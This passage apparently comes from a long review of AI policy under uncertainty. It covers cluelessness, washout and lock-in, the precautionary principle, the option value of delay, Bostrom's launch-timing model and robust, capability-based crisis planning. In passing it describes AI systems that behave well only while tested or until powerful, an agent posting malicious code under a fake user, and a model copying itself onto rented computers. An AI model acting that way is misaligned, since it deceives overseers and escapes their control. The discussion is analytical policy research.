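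She calls this simple cluelessness. In what she calls complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to expect lasting benefits, quite different reasons to expect lasting harm, and no clear way to weigh them. Charities that hand out mosquito nets save children's lives, which affects the size of later generations. Some people argue that the world already has too many people, and others that it has too few. Their arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they balance.

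*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Purely simple cases are certainly hard to find. Even helping someone across a road might make onlookers a little more helpful, and ignoring that person has no matching effect.

Slowing AI is a clear example of complex cluelessness. It would affect who is born, and each of those effects is as likely as its opposite, but the same isn't true of its other effects. A slowdown might give researchers time to learn how to control AI systems. It might also let less careful developers take the lead, or leave people facing pandemics for longer without AI's help. Greaves does not discuss AI, but her examples include large government decisions, such as whether to go to war.

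She suggests that in such cases it may be rational to hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose that, on the best available arguments, slowing AI might raise the chance of a good long-run future by four percentage points or lower it by three. Greaves considers three rules for what a government may then do:

- It may choose any option unless another is better on every estimate. Here it may slow AI or not, as it likes.
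- It may choose an option only if no other is better on any estimate. Here both choices are wrong.
- If the estimates disagree about which option is best, there is no definite answer. Here it is indeterminate whether the government may slow AI.

Greaves thinks the last rule best captures how uncomfortable such decisions feel, but none of the rules determines what the government should do. She also points out that people face the same problem when they choose a degree or decide whether to have children, and most manage without much distress.

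People who can't predict the distant effects of their choices rely on the effects they can foresee. A government could do the same with AI and compare policies only by their effects over the next few decades. That would be reasonable, but the danger from AI in the year 3000 would then play no part in the decision. Anyone who appeals to that danger has to give a reason for thinking that a particular policy is more likely to reduce it than to increase it.

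### A billion years

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Eric Schwitzgebel draws on both doubts to argue that we can't be justified in believing that anything we could do now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now.

Schwitzgebel shows how easily people can invent stories about the distant future by making a case for starting a nuclear war, which he doesn't want. Suppose the war has a 5% chance of destroying humanity, but otherwise frightens the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% a century to 1.9% for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of lasting that long would be 13.3% without the war and 14.0% with it. He argues that we have no good way to tell whether this story is worse than the ones longtermists prefer.

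He then argues that even if we could tell which actions would help, they would help too little to count. For an action to matter in a billion years, an unbroken chain of events has to connect it to the result. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking each century, its chance of lasting that long is less than one in 10^1,000,000. Even if the chance of a break were only 1% per million years, the chain would have a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion years.

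He also argues that if there is any chance that the universe lasts for ever and that every action has infinitely many good and bad effects, the sum of those effects is undefined, and we can't use expected values to rank two actions. But this argument applies to any attempt to add up all the effects of an action without a time limit, whether the action concerns AI or mosquito nets.

Schwitzgebel's argument is much weaker over the shorter periods that matter here. With a 1% chance of a break per million years, the chain would have a 99.99% chance of surviving ten thousand years, though with a 50% chance per century it would almost certainly break. He accepts that some actions today might have good or bad effects on balance a thousand years from now. He thinks we should take AI risk seriously for its possible effects on our grandchildren and, much more conjecturally, on people six hundred years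 from now. He thinks we should give no weight to the future beyond some point between a thousand and a billion years from now, but he doesn't know where that point is.

### Lock-in

The main reply to washing out is that AI could itself bring the cancelling rate close to zero. It might do so through lock-in, which makes something, such as a set of values or a ruler's hold on power, nearly impossible to change. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

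Institutions have usually drifted from their founders' aims because people forget, reinterpret and die. A founder can leave a constitution, but later judges have to guess what it means in cases nobody foresaw. Because AI systems would allow exact copying, an institution could store an entire digital mind that held the founding values and start a fresh copy whenever it needed a ruling.

Computers can also correct errors before they build up. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its values, and each digit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks. If the computer always restores the majority version, a given digit goes wrong only about once in 10¹⁷ checks. A scribe who has only the previous copy can't do this. If each copying spoils 0.1% of the words, about 37% of the original words remain after a thousand copyings. Keeping digital copies far apart would also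 protect them from local disasters.

Finally, such an institution would never need a successor. Suppose human rulers last 25 years on average and each new one has a 95% chance of keeping the founder's aims. The chance that those aims survive is 13% after 1,000 years and about one in a billion after 10,000. AI systems that don't age would avoid this risk. If they also did the work of soldiers and officials, they could not be talked into a coup so long as they kept their original goals.

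Such an institution would still need enough power to defeat its rivals. Finnveden and colleagues imagine most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set it up and defend it. They argue that this would be technically feasible, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will happen.

Schwitzgebel thinks a system too rigid to change might not be able to handle problems its founders did not foresee. He also doubts that we could bind creative, intelligent descendants to our values forever. Even Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case, and admits in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy". Nobody has ever built an institution capable of lock-in, so the evidence for it consists of engineering arguments, which are more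 convincing about storing values than about governing people.

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in a 2025 essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, that events this century could also have lasting effects in other ways. Rulers might stop ageing. People might design their descendants' values, or alter their own minds so that they never change their views. If technology eventually stopped advancing, no new inventions would upset the existing order. These possibilities make lasting influence more plausible, since not all of them need to happen, but each is a forecast about technology that does not exist.

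Lock-in would greatly increase the influence of choices made shortly before it. Suppose it happens in thirty years, and that the chance of an action's effects being cancelled is 1% a year until then and one in a million a year afterwards. An action that affects which values people lock in would have a 74% chance of still mattering in thirty years and a 73% chance of still mattering in 10,000. Without lock-in, the latter chance would be practically zero. If lock-in had only a 10% chance of happening, the action would still have a 7% chance of mattering after 10,000 years.

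Lock-in also complicates the argument from unpredictability. Once it had happened, people could forecast some features of the world 10,000 years later better than we can forecast the next fifty years, because they would know what its rulers wanted, though they might still have no idea what machines would be able to do. Before it happened, nobody would know whose values would win. So AI could make the far future both more predictable and more dangerous, since a mistake made during a few decades of uncertainty might last for millions of years.

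The lock-in argument addresses the worry that the effects of present choices will wash out, but not the worry about cluelessness. A person could be sure that lock-in was coming and still not know whether slowing AI would lead to better or worse values.

### Whether a delay would last

Matthew Barnett (2026) started a debate about this on the Effective Altruism Forum with *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He notes that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, even with plenty of data, so he does not believe anyone who claims to know what delaying AI would do over billions of years. He thinks advocates of delay have to show that it would put the world on a permanently better path rather than merely postpone a world run by AI.

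Barnett was answering Nick Bostrom's argument that reducing the risk of extinction by even a tiny amount matters more than speeding up technology, because people could one day fill the cosmos with more than 10²³ lives. Barnett thinks the argument applies to asteroids but not to AI. An asteroid might leave no civilisation behind, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably build one of their own. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement and considers it terrible for the eight billion people alive but not for the cosmos.

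Tarsney's calculation has the same feature, because the state he wants to preserve is the existence of an intelligent civilisation, and an AI civilisation might count as one. Replacing humans with AI would still be a lasting change, so Barnett's argument depends on whether the machines' lives would be worth as much as the human lives they replaced. Some people think AI systems would have no experiences at all, in which case their activity across the cosmos would benefit nobody. Barnett thinks this view is confused, but the question remains unsettled.

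He prefers to weigh the lives of people alive today. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die in the meantime. On those figures, a one-year delay would lead to up to 100 million deaths, or 1.25% of eight billion people, so it would have to reduce the risk by about 1.25 percentage points to be worthwhile. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a smaller reduction, as long as they expected the benefit to last.

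Barnett is right that delaying AGI does not by itself bring a lasting benefit. If people built AGI in 2045 instead of 2035 and everything else stayed the same, the world 10,000 years later would be ten years behind where it would otherwise have been. A lasting benefit would depend on how people used the extra decade, such as by learning to control AI systems or making it harder for one government to seize power. People who favour delay usually want the time for such purposes, but Barnett also doubts that it would help. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. That is good evidence about technologies whose failures people can survive and correct, but weak evidence about a technology whose first serious failure might cause extinction or lock-in.

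One commenter on his post suggested that the amount of change limits prediction more than the number of years does. If the world economy grew ten times as fast, people who can now predict a few decades ahead might be able to predict only a few years ahead. That would make it harder to rely on lock-in. If rapid change raised the cancelling rate to 10% a year, an action taken thirty years before lock-in would have a 5% chance of still mattering when lock-in came.

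## Does not knowing favour acting now or waiting?

Governments had to decide how to handle poorly understood dangers long before anyone asked them to regulate AI. Many adopted the precautionary principle in environmental law. The weak form of the principle is hard to reject, and the strong form would settle the question in favour of caution if it worked.

### Two forms of the precautionary principle

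The best-known statement of the weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It does not allow governments to use "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

This removes one excuse for government inaction but leaves several others. Officials can still refuse a measure because it costs too much or because they see no serious threat. Applied to AI, the weak form would rule out the argument that all safety testing should wait until the danger is proved, but it wouldn't settle how much testing a government should pay for.

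The strong form comes from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and puts the burden of proof on the "proponent of an activity". Under a rule like this, an AI company would have to show that a system was safe before releasing it.

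The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all. Banning an AI system might prevent a disaster, but it might also prevent the system from finding a cure for cancer. Anyone proposing the ban would have to prove that it was harmless, which nobody could do.

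Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance only because people look at some of the risks and neglect the rest. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they tend to assume that nature is safe and new technology is dangerous. Someone who can vividly imagine an AI disaster but doesn't think about the patients AI might have saved will conclude that the principle clearly supports a ban. Sunstein still supports some precautions, and thinks it makes sense to spend a lot to guard against a small chance of disaster, as countries do to prevent terrorism.

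Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the principle partly because its burden of proof makes firms research the risks of what they sell. This is an advantage, since an AI company knows more about its systems than any regulator does. But somebody has to decide how much proof is enough. If nobody can foresee what a system's successors will do, no company could meet a strict standard, and the burden of proof would amount to a ban.

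### Narrower rules for catastrophes

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 to keep the precautionary principle only for certain disasters. Sunstein (2024) explains the proposal in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* and considers how such rules would apply to AI. Gardiner imagines a choice between two options. The first will either give you $100 or get you shot. The second will give you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second option seems sensible, because its worst outcome is much less bad. Choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome is called maximin.

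Gardiner recommends maximin when three conditions, which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls, hold together:

- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- people care little about what they could gain beyond what the safe option guarantees;
- the risky option could lead to something that they can hardly accept.

He adds that the threat has to be realistic, so an invented horror doesn't count.

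The distant future of AI easily meets the first condition. Sunstein quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who remarked that a political scientist could be made to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it. Extinction meets the third condition, but the second is doubtful. In Gardiner's example the cautious person gives up $50, whereas people who renounced advanced AI might give up cures for most diseases. Sunstein warns against maximin in this situation, where removing the worst case would also remove large benefits or "miracles".

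Another problem is that the safe option may have the same worst outcome, since humanity could die out in a nuclear war or a pandemic without ever building superintelligence. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer either course. A defender could answer that extinction is much less likely without superintelligence, but this relies on probabilities, and the first condition was that nobody had reliable ones.

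Sunstein thinks maximin is generally a terrible rule for regulators, but in *Maximin* (2020) he finds it attractive in a few cases, such as when the worst outcome is very bad and not improbable. His earlier *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) offers two narrower principles. The first is to take special precautions against possible catastrophes, because people fail to appreciate how much even unlikely ones matter. The second is that when regulators don't know the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later.

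### Paying to find out

The idea of paying for an option comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a piece of wild land or preserve it. The owners of a forest can build on it next year if they leave it alone this year, but they can't turn a building site back into an old forest. If they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher showed that this loss is a reason against building now, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

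The same reasoning applies to launching a powerful AI system. Suppose a launch has a 90% chance of gaining 20 units of value and a 10% chance of losing 100, and that waiting loses 3.

1. Launching now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.
2. If waiting reveals whether the system is safe, people launch it only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 − 3 = 15.
3. If waiting reveals nothing, people are left with the original gamble and have paid for the delay, so waiting is worth 8 − 3 = 5.
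4. If the chance of learning the truth is *q*, waiting is worth 15*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 + 10*q*. This exceeds 8 when *q* is greater than 30%.

Choosing to wait doesn't require an exact probability of disaster. If waiting is certain to reveal the truth, it is better than launching now whenever the chance of disaster is above 3%, and better than giving up the system for good whenever that chance is below 85%. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% can therefore agree to wait, provided both expect to learn something from waiting.

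This is a problem for the argument from unpredictability. If nobody will ever be able to tell what AI will do, *q* is zero and a delay is a waste, so the only sensible choices are to launch or to give up AI permanently. The professor in *Erewhon* wanted the machines destroyed rather than paused, which is consistent with this. A ten-year delay might well show whether a particular system is safe, but it would show little about what machines will be able to do in 10,000 years.

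The example also depends on the loss being irreversible. If people could switch off a bad system after losing only 5, launching would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 = 17.5, which is better than waiting, even if waiting gave perfect information. Trial and error is the most efficient way to learn about things that can safely go wrong, such as Barnett's examples of aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics.

Sunstein points out that officials can seldom calculate whether waiting is worthwhile, because they lack the same information that makes them consider waiting. He cites American guidance, in force until 2023, that allowed agencies to put off a decision until they had better data but warned that delay has drawbacks too. He is discussing delays to regulation, which can kill many people in a pandemic. People who want to delay AI want the opposite, so the case for waiting depends on who is supposed to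 wait and for what.

### Holding back AI

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled a slow introduction of AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes the economy grow faster, but nobody knows at first whether it is open to disastrous misuse. If disaster strikes, some of the industries that have adopted the technology can't stop using it. People become more confident that it is safe as time passes without a disaster, so the best plan is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later.

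Evidence about whether a technology is dangerous can accumulate over time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in any year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 4%.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, as it might if criminals and honest firms used the same AI. Unregulated companies adopt too quickly when they don't bear all of the damage, and applying the same policy to every industry generally doesn't fully correct this.

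Years without serious harm from AI are reassuring only if the danger would have become apparent by then. A decade in which few people used AI would provide little evidence of what would happen once everybody relied on it. A system that pursued its own goals might also behave well until it was powerful enough that it no longer had to.

Acemoglu has since signed a much stronger demand, the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is Tegmark, released it on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Its signatories ask governments to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and under control and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories,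 including five Nobel laureates.

The Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reports a poll of Americans that the Institute released with the Statement. In it, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing, unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because someone can dislike unregulated development and still want their country to win a regulated race.

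The signatories disagree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is not a ban, "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The right description depends on whether scientists could ever reach the consensus. The sceptical and worried participants in the 2023 debate on AI risk hardly changed their views after eight weeks of argument, and the Statement does not specify what evidence should persuade them. In the example above, six waits that each lose 3 and reveal nothing would lose 18 in total, which is all that a fully informed decision is worth.

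The signatories have a good reply, though, about what people would lose by waiting. Many of them want companies to go on building AI tools for particular problems in health, energy and education. If such tools can deliver most of the benefits, people would lose much less by waiting for superintelligence than by halting AI altogether, so a longer wait would be easier to justify.

### Holding back effort

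Hanson would let AI advance and save most of the effort to make it safe for later. In a September 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he agreed that AI would deserve a fair amount of work at some point, but thought it was too soon. He argued that people will know more later about what AI systems look like and how the economy uses them, and that the resources they save in the meantime will grow.

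He asks us to imagine asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have had no idea where to begin, and founding a field of study to prepare for these problems would have been absurd. The comparison is a persuasive argument against trying to solve the AI problems of the year 3000 now.

At 5% interest after inflation, $1 million saved today becomes about $11.5 million in fifty years. If there is also a 1% chance each year that it becomes too late to do anything, for instance because a disaster has already happened, the fund is worth about $7 million on average. Saving remains better than spending now until that yearly chance reaches nearly 5%. But some research takes time as well as money. If one discovery depends on another, eleven times the budget may not produce in one year what would otherwise take ten.

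Hanson allows an exception for problems that arrive without warning. Yudkowsky had argued to him that AI might improve so suddenly that nobody could influence it afterwards (a "foom"). Hanson agrees that this would justify early work. If human-level AI were on average two centuries away but equally likely to appear in any year, it would have a 0.5% chance of appearing next year, which he thinks is high enough to act on. But he considers such a leap unlikely because most innovation consists of many small improvements. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for example, rose fairly smoothly. He therefore expected to see concrete signs of trouble while there was still time to respond.

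Hanson also thought at the time that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. AI has since advanced much faster than that estimate would suggest. His rule was to leave problems alone until they "show themselves in a substantial form", and some now have. Christiano's AI agent that posted malicious code and invented a fake user is the kind of concrete case Hanson wanted to wait for. By his rule, work on today's systems is no longer premature, though his argument still holds for problems that nobody can yet describe.

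Hanson also favoured waiting because the public might learn from early alarms to ignore later ones. That is a risk, but so is silence, because people who hear nothing about a danger won't prepare for it either.

Delaying AI is different from delaying safety work, and it is hard to justify doing both. A pause on AI is valuable mainly for what people learn during it, so delaying safety research as well would keep the drawbacks of the pause with little of the benefit.

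### What a delay costs people alive now

Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work gave many people their reasons for caution, now makes one of the most detailed cases against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

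He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it lengthens people's lives on average when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

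Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Roughly speaking, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than the share of people who would die during that year but would have survived a launch. In his model, about 2.5% of people die each year. If a launch has a 20% risk, four-fifths of them would have survived it, so the share is about 2%. If the risk is 80%, the share is only about 0.5%. If *m*₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year), *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk, his formula implies that people should launch once the risk falls to

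(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

The table gives this figure, along with how long people would have to wait for it.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
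| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when research is very fast, because most of it is soon done. They are often short when research is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. As in the simpler example, the length of the wait depends on how much people gain from it.

A rule that accepts a 19% chance of extinction will appal many readers. It accepts so much risk partly because Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. In *A simple model of AI deployment risk*, Damon Binder (2021) considered the survival of humanity instead, and was surprised to find that even then a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. He warned that people who selfishly value their own survival should accept a higher risk. For humanity as a whole, ordinary deaths are not a reason to hurry, and the danger in waiting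 is that something else will wipe everyone out first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year and research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year. Humanity should then launch when the risk falls to about 1%, not 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that would take about 38 years instead of 9.

Even for people alive now, the answer depends on how they value later years. If the choice is between launching immediately and never launching, Bostrom's assumptions imply that the highest risk worth taking is 97% when people value all years equally, but about 44% when they value each year 3% less than the one before. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, it rises to about 72%. He adds that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. A failed launch would kill them all, including those who would rather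 have waited.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that the acceleration Bostrom argues for is abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he should have more to gain from haste than most people, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom doesn't regard the model as a complete guide to policy. At the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that they would have to consider other important factors.

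His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, then perhaps pause before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after such a system exists, because researchers can study the system itself and use it to help with their work.

Bostrom also models safety tests, which let people launch sooner if the results are good and later if they are bad. In his model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test. Such a system would pass three tests in a row about half the time, and one with a 95% risk about once in 8,000 attempts, if neither improved between tests. The tests can therefore identify a very dangerous system but can't easily distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They would be even less informative about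 a system that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them, a possibility the model leaves out.

### Rivals who don't wait

A developer who waits can't make everyone else wait. In the earlier example, suppose that waiting is certain to reveal the truth, but there is a chance *R* that a rival will launch a similar system first, with the same odds and the same effects on everybody. Waiting is then worth 15 − 10*R*, which is better than launching now unless *R* is above 70%. If the rival is careless and has a 20% chance of causing disaster, waiting is better only when *R* is below about 32%. Cowen thinks that America's rivals would almost certainly press on, and if so, launching now is better in both cases.

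Bostrom lists other ways in which a pause could backfire. Research might move to secret programmes or to the military, if governments exempted national security. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leapt ahead when it ended. A government strong enough to enforce the pause might use its powers for other purposes, or a temporary halt might become permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these are, and a long list of possible failures is no stronger evidence against a pause than a long list of possible disasters is against AI. He also mentions that even a failed campaign for a pause might have some benefits, such as more money for safety research.

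Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. However, he thinks any lead is currently only a few months. If American and Chinese projects were level, neither could pause alone without falling behind, but he suggests that both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. A few months could be enough if safety research speeds up once AGI exists. He plausibly argues that it will, but there has not yet been an AGI to test this on.

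## Can policy do without a long-range forecast?

People can use Bostrom's formula to decide when to launch superintelligence only if they can estimate how dangerous it is and how fast research is making it safer. Lempert and colleagues, who defined deep uncertainty, designed a method for choosing policies when people can't agree on such numbers. They ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. If the method works, governments can prepare for AI without predicting what it will be able to do.

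### Choosing a policy before choosing a future

Planners usually make a forecast and then pick the policy that suits it best. Decision making under deep uncertainty works in a different order:

1. List many different futures without deciding which is likeliest. Lempert and colleagues recommend hundreds to millions, which a computer can generate.
2. Work out how each policy would turn out in every one of them.
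3. Prefer a robust policy, meaning one that does tolerably well in most of the futures, even if it is the best in none.
4. Choose signals to watch for, and plan how to change course if they appear.

A small example with invented scores, from 0 for a disaster to 100, shows how this works.

| Policy | AI progress stalls | Progress is steady and mistakes are fixable | Progress is sudden and systems are dangerous |
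|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Ban advanced AI | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Test AI systems and halt development if the tests reveal danger | 55 | 85 | 60 |

Someone sure of steady progress would choose no new rules, and someone sure of sudden danger would choose the ban. If the forecast is wrong, having no new rules can score 70 points below the best policy, and the ban can score 80 below. Testing is never the best policy, but it is never more than 15 points below the best.

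People with very different forecasts can also agree on testing. If we leave out the future in which progress stalls, testing has the highest expected score for anyone who puts the chance of sudden danger between 20% and 87%. But someone who puts it at 5% should still prefer no new rules. So the method still needs probabilities, though they can be much rougher than the ones ordinary planning needs. Planners also have to judge which futures are plausible enough to list, or they would have to prepare for far-fetched futures as carefully as for likely ones.

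Lempert and colleagues applied the method to the problem of combining economic growth with protecting the environment over the 21st century. They used a computer model to test several fixed policies, from staying the course to a crash effort, and found that none was robust. The policy that did best set environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusted its measures every year to meet them, within a limit on costs. It did well in a wide range of futures under each of the four sets of values they used to judge the results. It still failed in a few futures, which they described so that a government could decide whether to accept the risk of them.

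### Four futures for 2030

Planners who want to apply the method to AI already have a list of futures, though it does not reach far. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) present it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which they prepared with guidance from more than 100 experts. The list comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and contains four scenarios for 2030:

- Progress stalls, as it did for the speed of passenger aircraft after 1960, and AI systems remain unreliable.
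- Progress slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did, and AI systems become useful assistants.
- Progress continues, as it did for computer chips over five decades, and AI systems can do many professional tasks that take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates, as DNA sequencing did, and AI systems match or surpass people at intellectual work.

The OECD's analysis treats all four as plausible. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why forecasters can't narrow them down. Scores on standard tests are a poor guide to what AI systems can do in real work, so even an accurate forecast of the scores would leave the practical effects uncertain. Some capabilities appear suddenly, as when models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Nobody knows how much AI will speed up AI research, or whether data, energy and money will run short after 2030.

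Some figures in their report are already out of date. It said the length of the software tasks AI systems could complete was doubling about every seven months, and METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is about half that.

Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, but they say regulators will need to consider rules that can adapt to rapid changes or withstand them. A law that covered only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power would be a poor choice. Bengio and colleagues estimate that each year, developers can reach the same performance with between a half and a sixth of the computing power needed the year before. After four years, a developer could build an equally capable model with between a sixteenth and a 1,300th of the original amount. A legislature can't know in advance how far to lower the limit, but it can tell a regulator to review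 it every year.

### Measures that pay off in most futures

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by RAND, recommends investments that would be worthwhile whether transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology. For governments, these include technical expertise, the means to test AI systems, ways to track their progress, and forums for international cooperation. Language models drafted most of the text under the direction of four human authors, who checked it. The report brings together other people's research and contains no new experiments.

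The RAND paper compares this to military planning. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The paper also distinguishes such investments from policies that make sense only on one timetable, such as strict near-term safety requirements if powerful AI is coming soon, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it isn't. Even where a government can wait for evidence before acting, it may need to prepare first. Unemployment schemes and retraining programmes can take years to set up, so a government that started work on them only after mass layoffs would leave people without help when they most needed it.

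In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give similar advice, though they start from a more sceptical position. They reject policies that depend on estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself. For example, governments could fund research into how criminals actually use AI, about which little is known, and require companies to report failures. When comparing policies, officials would also consider how each one affects the evidence available. Open models, for instance, are easier for outside researchers to study, but companies can more easily monitor the use of closed ones.

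Their other aim is resilience, the ability to take a shock without losing what matters most. It includes preparations such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and defences against attacks that AI might make easier. It also includes support for a free press and fair labour markets, which would help a society withstand many shocks unrelated to AI.

The two sets of recommendations overlap a good deal, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the whole idea of superintelligence and the RAND paper takes early AGI seriously. This is some evidence that people can agree on policies without agreeing on a forecast, but the shared measures are mostly those that require little sacrifice. The RAND paper warns that hasty regulation could favour big companies over small ones and discourage useful research, and that people could use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of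 spending on precautions. Building up expertise does not settle how much regulatory harm or precautionary spending a government should accept.

### Planning by what a government can do

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) asks what capabilities a government would need in a crisis. The paper argues that Britain has relied too heavily on prediction. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with COVID-19.

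Mengesha and colleagues, citing sources from 2018 and 2021, also say that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. Under such a rule, officials could leave out a danger from AI just because nobody could show that it would arrive within two years.

Mengesha and colleagues' alternative is to work from imagined scenarios, such as an unreleased AI model copying itself onto rented computers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone would have the legal power to order a shutdown. The researchers list 65 abilities and 28 scenarios, which cover biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each pairing of ability and scenario, they ask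 whether the ability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how much good it would do and how bad its side effects would be.

They have rated only 13 of the abilities so far, none more than twice, so their results mainly illustrate the method. For all but one of the 13, a government would generally have to prepare in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, so a government with only half of them might be hardly better off than one with none.

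Getting institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules the researchers used to set priorities. However, getting institutions to work together could stop a crisis in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a system already in use could do so in 32%. A government that prefers policies that help in most futures may therefore neglect the ones it would need in the worst futures.

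The results also depend on which scenarios are on the list. Adding more cyberattacks makes defences against cyberattacks look more useful, just as Alexander could make his alien starship look safer by inventing harmless reasons for its visit. American emergency planners once worked from 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and this skewed the abilities they asked for. Mengesha and colleagues try to limit the bias by choosing a few characteristics in advance, such as whether anybody intends the harm, and looking for a scenario to fit every combination. They accept that if nobody assigns probabilities to the scenarios, choosing which ones to include does so implicitly.

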